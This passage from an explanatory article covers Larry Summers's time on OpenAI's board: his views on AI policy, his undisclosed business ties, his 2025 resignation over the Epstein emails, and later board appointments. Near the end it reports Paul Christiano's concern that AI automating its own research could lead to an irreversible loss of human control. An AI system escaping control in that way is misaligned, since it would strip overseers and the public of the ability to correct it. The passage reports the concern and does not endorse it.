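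His later comments were about who should control AI. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI "can't be left to the AI geniuses". He doubted that the world would have done well if the physicists at Los Alamos had controlled nuclear weapons, though he thought General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would have done badly without Oppenheimer. He did not think the US government was "remotely set up" to handle AI. He said, admitting that he was exaggerating, that the antitrust officials and national security officials who deal with big technology companies had never met each other except at cocktail parties.

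He was wary, though, of nationalising AI or regulating it rigidly. When Walker asked at what point the government should nationalise AI, Summers rejected the premise, saying the United States had reached the moon and managed computing without nationalisation. He wanted officials to know what was going on and stay close to the main companies, but warned that committing to one regulatory structure could do harm if it turned out to be wrong. In September 2025 he said he instinctively favoured "fast feedback and adaptation" over extensive planning. In the GZERO Media interview, before he joined the board, he had worried that influential groups whose own work was at risk would push for rules that slowed AI down.

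These views are compatible, but Summers did not back any particular safety rule in his three long interviews of 2024. Fast feedback is a sensible approach to mistakes that people can notice and reverse, but it protects much less against a single failure too large to recover from.

Summers was more definite about OpenAI's own structure. In October 2024, two months before OpenAI announced its restructuring plan, Walker asked him how becoming a public benefit corporation would change the company's incentives. Summers answered that such a company could have every incentive to act responsibly that a nonprofit has, and that nonprofit hospitals often behave commercially anyway. He added that the law limited how far nonprofits could control businesses, and that OpenAI needed a form that could raise capital. His answer is the best public evidence of his view of the restructuring, and it suggests that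 he favoured the conversion in principle. The hospital example shows that nonprofit status does not guarantee good behaviour, but not that a public benefit corporation would behave as well. The law also evidently allowed nonprofits some control over businesses, since the final terms kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control.

### China and security

Summers thought the two economic questions that mattered most for American security were technological leadership and the ability to pay for defence. He called the world's dependence on Taiwan for chips "immensely problematic", and he wanted and expected a second, larger CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. But he thought people exaggerate how easily a shortage can cripple an economy. Allied bombers targeted Germany's few ball-bearing plants in the Second World War, yet production suffered remarkably little.

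He made a similar argument about espionage. Walker suggested that China must already be stealing secrets from American AI laboratories. Summers accepted that security was overwhelmingly important, but said that Americans in the 1800s had struggled to copy British textile mills even though they could get the blueprints. He added that too much secrecy might slow the open exchange of ideas that kept the United States ahead.

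By September 2025 Summers was openly sceptical of alarm about China, which reminded him of American fears of the Soviet Union in 1960 and Japan in 1990. He said he did not pretend to know the answers on export controls, the main American tool for keeping advanced chips from China.

### Catastrophic risk

At the Council on Foreign Relations, the technology investor Esther Dyson asked how to stop companies with predatory business models from misusing AI. Summers said that worried him less than "the wrong people using it for the wrong purposes", or fakes that undermine public communication. He did not discuss an AI system that its makers could not control in any of the three long interviews of 2024.

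Summers almost certainly knew about the risk of losing control of AI. He told Walker that he spent about a day a week on OpenAI, more than the five hours in the nonprofit's tax return, and that he used some of that time to study the technology through tutorials and talks with staff. He also based his largest predictions on AI's capacity to improve itself, which is one of the main reasons safety researchers give for fearing a loss of control. Summers treated that capacity almost entirely as a source of growth. He may have said more in board meetings, but in public he didn't discuss loss of control, the risk most closely tied to OpenAI's purpose.

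### His outside roles

Summers made many of these comments while he had money or a position in the industry he was describing. Fortune reported that he was a paid contributor to Bloomberg TV until he withdrew from public life in November 2025. Bloomberg's December 2023 article disclosed both that role and his OpenAI seat. The hosts of his three long interviews in 2024 all mentioned OpenAI, so their audiences knew about his most important connection.

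On 15 August 2024, SandboxAQ, which sells AI tools for finance, drug development and national security, announced that Summers had joined its advisory board (SandboxAQ, 2024). In the announcement, he praised the company and said AI was "moving to new levels of impact". *SandboxAQ Adds Former U.S. Treasury Secretary Dr. Lawrence H. Summers to Board* (2024), the version published by insideHPC, mentions his OpenAI seat.

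A month later Mercor (2024), a start-up that used AI to recruit experts for technology companies and AI laboratories, named him among the investors in its $30 million funding round. D'Angelo invested too, and Reuters' *AI hiring platform Mercor backed by Dorsey, Peter Thiel in $30 million* noted that both men were OpenAI directors. Mercor then began supplying experts to help train AI models, a service that laboratories such as OpenAI need, according to Contrary Research. That made it a potential supplier to the company the two men oversaw. Their declarations of interest to OpenAI are not public.

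The *Biography* on Summers's website listed OpenAI, Skillsoft, D. E. Shaw and Citi, and said he advised "a range of companies" in finance and technology. It did not name SandboxAQ, Mercor or Bloomberg.

Critics had complained about such gaps before. In a March 2024 article for Harvard's student newspaper, Hauser, of the Revolving Door Project, said that when Summers called on the government to protect depositors at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, he did not mention his ties to two investors in Circle, the bank's largest depositor. Summers replied that he had no direct financial interest in the bank or in Circle, and that his website named his most significant roles. The Revolving Door Project's *Responding To Larry Summers* (2024) said the website had left out others, including Block, where he had been a director for more than a decade.

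There is no sign that OpenAI's fees changed Summers's opinions about AI, since he already held the main ones in April 2023. He had a interest in the industry even then, because he was advising Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor. The conflict of interest is more serious where he discussed policies that affected OpenAI directly. He defended its proposed corporate form in 2024, and in September 2025 he said the Biden administration's drive against large technology companies had been mostly misguided. In the same conversation, he declined to say whether AI companies were overvalued. Listeners who knew he was an OpenAI director could take that into account, but few would have known about his ties to SandboxAQ or Mercor.

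## Why did Summers resign, and what followed?

Summers resigned from OpenAI's board on 19 November 2025, a week after a congressional committee released his emails with Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. He resigned as part of a wider withdrawal from public life, and neither he nor OpenAI gave a reason related to his work as a director.

### The correspondence

Epstein pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to soliciting prostitution from a minor. Federal prosecutors charged him with sex trafficking in July 2019, and he killed himself in jail the next month.

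On 12 November 2025 the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform released about 20,000 pages of documents from Epstein's estate. They show that Summers was still writing to Epstein the day before Epstein's 2019 arrest, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Many of the messages were about politics, the White House and financial markets. *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (Metz, 2025) describes an exchange in which the two men discussed public attitudes to allegations of sexual harassment.

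The most damaging messages date from late 2018 and 2019. Summers, who was married, asked Epstein how to pursue a romantic relationship with a woman he called a mentee. He described his conversations with her to Epstein, who called himself Summers's "wing man" and commented on how Summers had handled them. By then the scale of Epstein's crimes was becoming widely known.

Earlier reports had raised questions about the people Summers associated with. These emails also concerned his own conduct towards a younger economist. To Vima reported that a women's committee of the American Economic Association, referring to abuse of power, said that "rarely has the intent behind such abuse been so clearly stated".

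The emails are not evidence that Summers took part in Epstein's crimes. According to the ABC News report *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI board in wake of Epstein email revelations* (Hutchinson, 2025), when he resigned, no survivor had accused him of wrongdoing and no public record suggested he was involved in the crimes. The Boston radio station WBUR (2025) reported that he had not faced any charges.

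### From the release to the resignation

Summers first responded with a short statement of regret, in which he called his association with Epstein a "major error in judgement". On 14 November, President Trump told the Justice Department to investigate Epstein's relationships with several people, including Summers.

On the evening of Monday 17 November, Summers said he was "deeply ashamed" and accepted the blame for having stayed in touch with Epstein. He would withdraw from public commitments while he tried to regain the trust of those closest to him, but would keep teaching, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, *Larry Summers to step back from public commitments* (2025).

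He did not say which commitments he meant. For two days it was unclear whether they included OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI's board after release of emails*. On the Tuesday he told his Harvard class that he was stepping back from public activities "for a while" but thought it very important to fulfil his teaching obligations. Students filmed him, and Kruesi and Ramer (2025) quoted the recording in *Harvard students capture Larry Summers insisting ‘it’s very important’*.

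Summers resigned from OpenAI on the Wednesday morning, saying the decision was "in line with" his earlier announcement. He said he was grateful to have served and excited about the company's potential. OpenAI's board said it respected his decision and appreciated "his many contributions and the perspective he brought", without mentioning Epstein.

Both statements present the resignation as Summers's own choice, but OpenAI has not said publicly whether it asked him to go. It is plausible that he chose to leave, because the withdrawal he had announced on the Monday exempted only teaching. However, organisations often describe departures they requested in the same way, and other institutions were cutting their ties with him that week.

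### What OpenAI could have known in 2023

Much of Summers's relationship with Epstein was public before Summers joined the board. In May 2020 Harvard published a review of its links to Epstein, who had given the university about $9 million between 1998 and 2008. His largest gift, pledged in 2003 while Summers was president, was $6.5 million for a research centre, the Program for Evolutionary Dynamics. Axios' *"The Leon Black route" at Harvard* (2020) quoted an early version of the centre's website, which credited Summers with establishing the centre after "an imaginative proposal by Jeffrey Epstein".

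The review contained little else about Summers. The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, found only one mention of him, in the description of that centre. This was partly because Harvard's president had asked the reviewers to examine Epstein's donations and his appointment as a visiting fellow, according to a letter the university published, and that did not require a full account of Epstein's friendships. A footnote recorded that one of Epstein's foundations had given $110,000 to a nonprofit run by Summers's wife, Elisa New. The reviewers did not look into that gift because it had not gone to Harvard.

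In May 2023, six months before OpenAI appointed Summers, The Wall Street Journal reported that he had scheduled more than a dozen meetings with Epstein between 2013 and 2016, years after Epstein's conviction. He had emailed Epstein in April 2014 for "small scale philanthropy advice" because he wanted to raise $1 million for New's online poetry project, and they had dinner two days later. Flight records from court cases also showed that Summers had flown on Epstein's aircraft at least four times.

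Summers's spokesperson told the Journal that he "deeply regrets being in contact with Epstein after his conviction". She said he had not asked Epstein for donations to Harvard after the conviction or personally received money from him. She also said New's nonprofit regretted taking Epstein's money and had later given a larger sum to a group working against sex trafficking.

The 2025 release revealed the later contact, up to July 2019, and the requests for advice about the mentee. These do not fit easily with the spokesperson's 2023 statement that the two men's interactions had "primarily focused on global economic issues". Just after Summers left OpenAI, a spokesperson confirmed that he and New had visited Epstein's private island for less than a day on their honeymoon in 2005, before Epstein's conviction.

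OpenAI has published no account of how it vetted Summers. It had very little time to vet him, since it announced the new board within hours of the calls he took on 21 November 2023. In GeekWire's account of that day's texts between Altman and Microsoft's executives, the only objection to Summers came from Brad Smith, who complained about his temperament.

But even a quick check would have turned up the friendship. The Journal's report was recent, and Axios mentioned the friendship in its profile of Summers when he was appointed. The people who chose him either missed it or accepted it. Haste also can't explain why he stayed, since the board had almost four months to reconsider his position before it added new directors in March 2024.

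OpenAI has a better defence over the emails that forced Summers out of public life, because they were private until the House committee released them and an ordinary background check would not have found them. Summers could have told OpenAI that the contact had continued until 2019, but it is not known whether anyone asked him or what he disclosed.

Harvard, Bloomberg and several think tanks had also kept him on after the 2023 report. Susan Dynarski, a Harvard economist, told the Journal that his power and his large network of former students and protégés explained a lot. The Reformed Journal's reviewer of Karen Hao's book treated the appointment as a sign that OpenAI thinks ordinary rules do not apply to it. It seems unfair to single out OpenAI, since the other institutions had made much the same judgement, although they were continuing existing relationships and OpenAI was making a new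 appointment.

### His other posts

Summers lost most of his other public roles the same week. He gave up his Bloomberg TV role, and The New York Times said it would not renew his contract as an opinion writer. He also left an advisory board at the bank Santander, the Budget Lab at Yale, the Center for Global Development (whose board he had chaired), and the Center for American Progress (a think tank close to the Democratic Party). By 19 November SandboxAQ no longer listed him as an adviser.

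On 2 December the American Economic Association, which had awarded Summers the Clark Medal, banned him for life from membership and from attending or speaking at its events.

Harvard said on 18 November that it was reviewing information about people at the university who appeared in the newly released documents, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard’s Epstein Probe Widened*. Fortune (2025) reported that Summers declined to comment on the new inquiry. He told his students on 18 November that he would keep teaching, but by the next evening he had gone on leave from his classes and from the Harvard Kennedy School centre he co-directed.

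Harvard widened its review on 11 February 2026 to cover donors and more of its faculty. On 25 February, Summers announced that he would give up his professorship at the end of the academic year. Congressman Jamie Raskin gave these dates in a letter to Harvard's president on 17 June, in which he asked for records of the university's dealings with Epstein. Raskin (2026) wrote that Harvard had by then announced no results apart from Summers's resignation and another professor's suspension on full pay.

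### OpenAI's boards after Summers

OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the board unanimously approved the restructuring, which OpenAI completed three weeks before Summers left. He presumably voted for it, unless he was absent or recused himself.

Summers was probably leaving both the Foundation's board and the corporation's, because the two shared every director except Kolter, who attends the corporation's board as a non-voting observer. OpenAI's statement referred only to its "Board of Directors".

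Eight directors remained at the Foundation: Taylor, Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Nakasone, Seligman and Adebayo Ogunlesi, chairman of the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners. GeekWire listed the same eight in May 2026. Only Taylor and D'Angelo were left from the initial three-member board.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI added two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Vélez founded and runs Nubank, a Latin American digital bank with more than 135 million customers. Vince is chairman and chief executive of BNY, an American financial services company, and was previously chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs. The OpenAI Foundation said they would bring experience leading global institutions through technological change.

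*OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointments to a possible sale of shares to the public, which Bloomberg had reported could come as soon as 2027. Like Summers, both men have close ties to Wall Street. But they joined eight months after he left, and OpenAI did not describe either as his replacement.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit laboratory. The Foundation said he is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models.

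Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the corporation's board. He and Kolter are now the two Foundation directors without a vote there, so OpenAI appears to have met its commitment to the attorneys general, several weeks ahead of the 28 October deadline. His appointment also partly answers critics who had said since 2023 that the board lacked people with a background in AI safety.

Christiano has been much more outspoken than Summers about losing control of AI. On 9 September, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that there was a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He reasons that AI may soon do AI research without human help. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which could make further improvements faster.

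Christiano did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion, and that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. He wanted outsiders to judge OpenAI and its competitors by behaviour and results they could verify.
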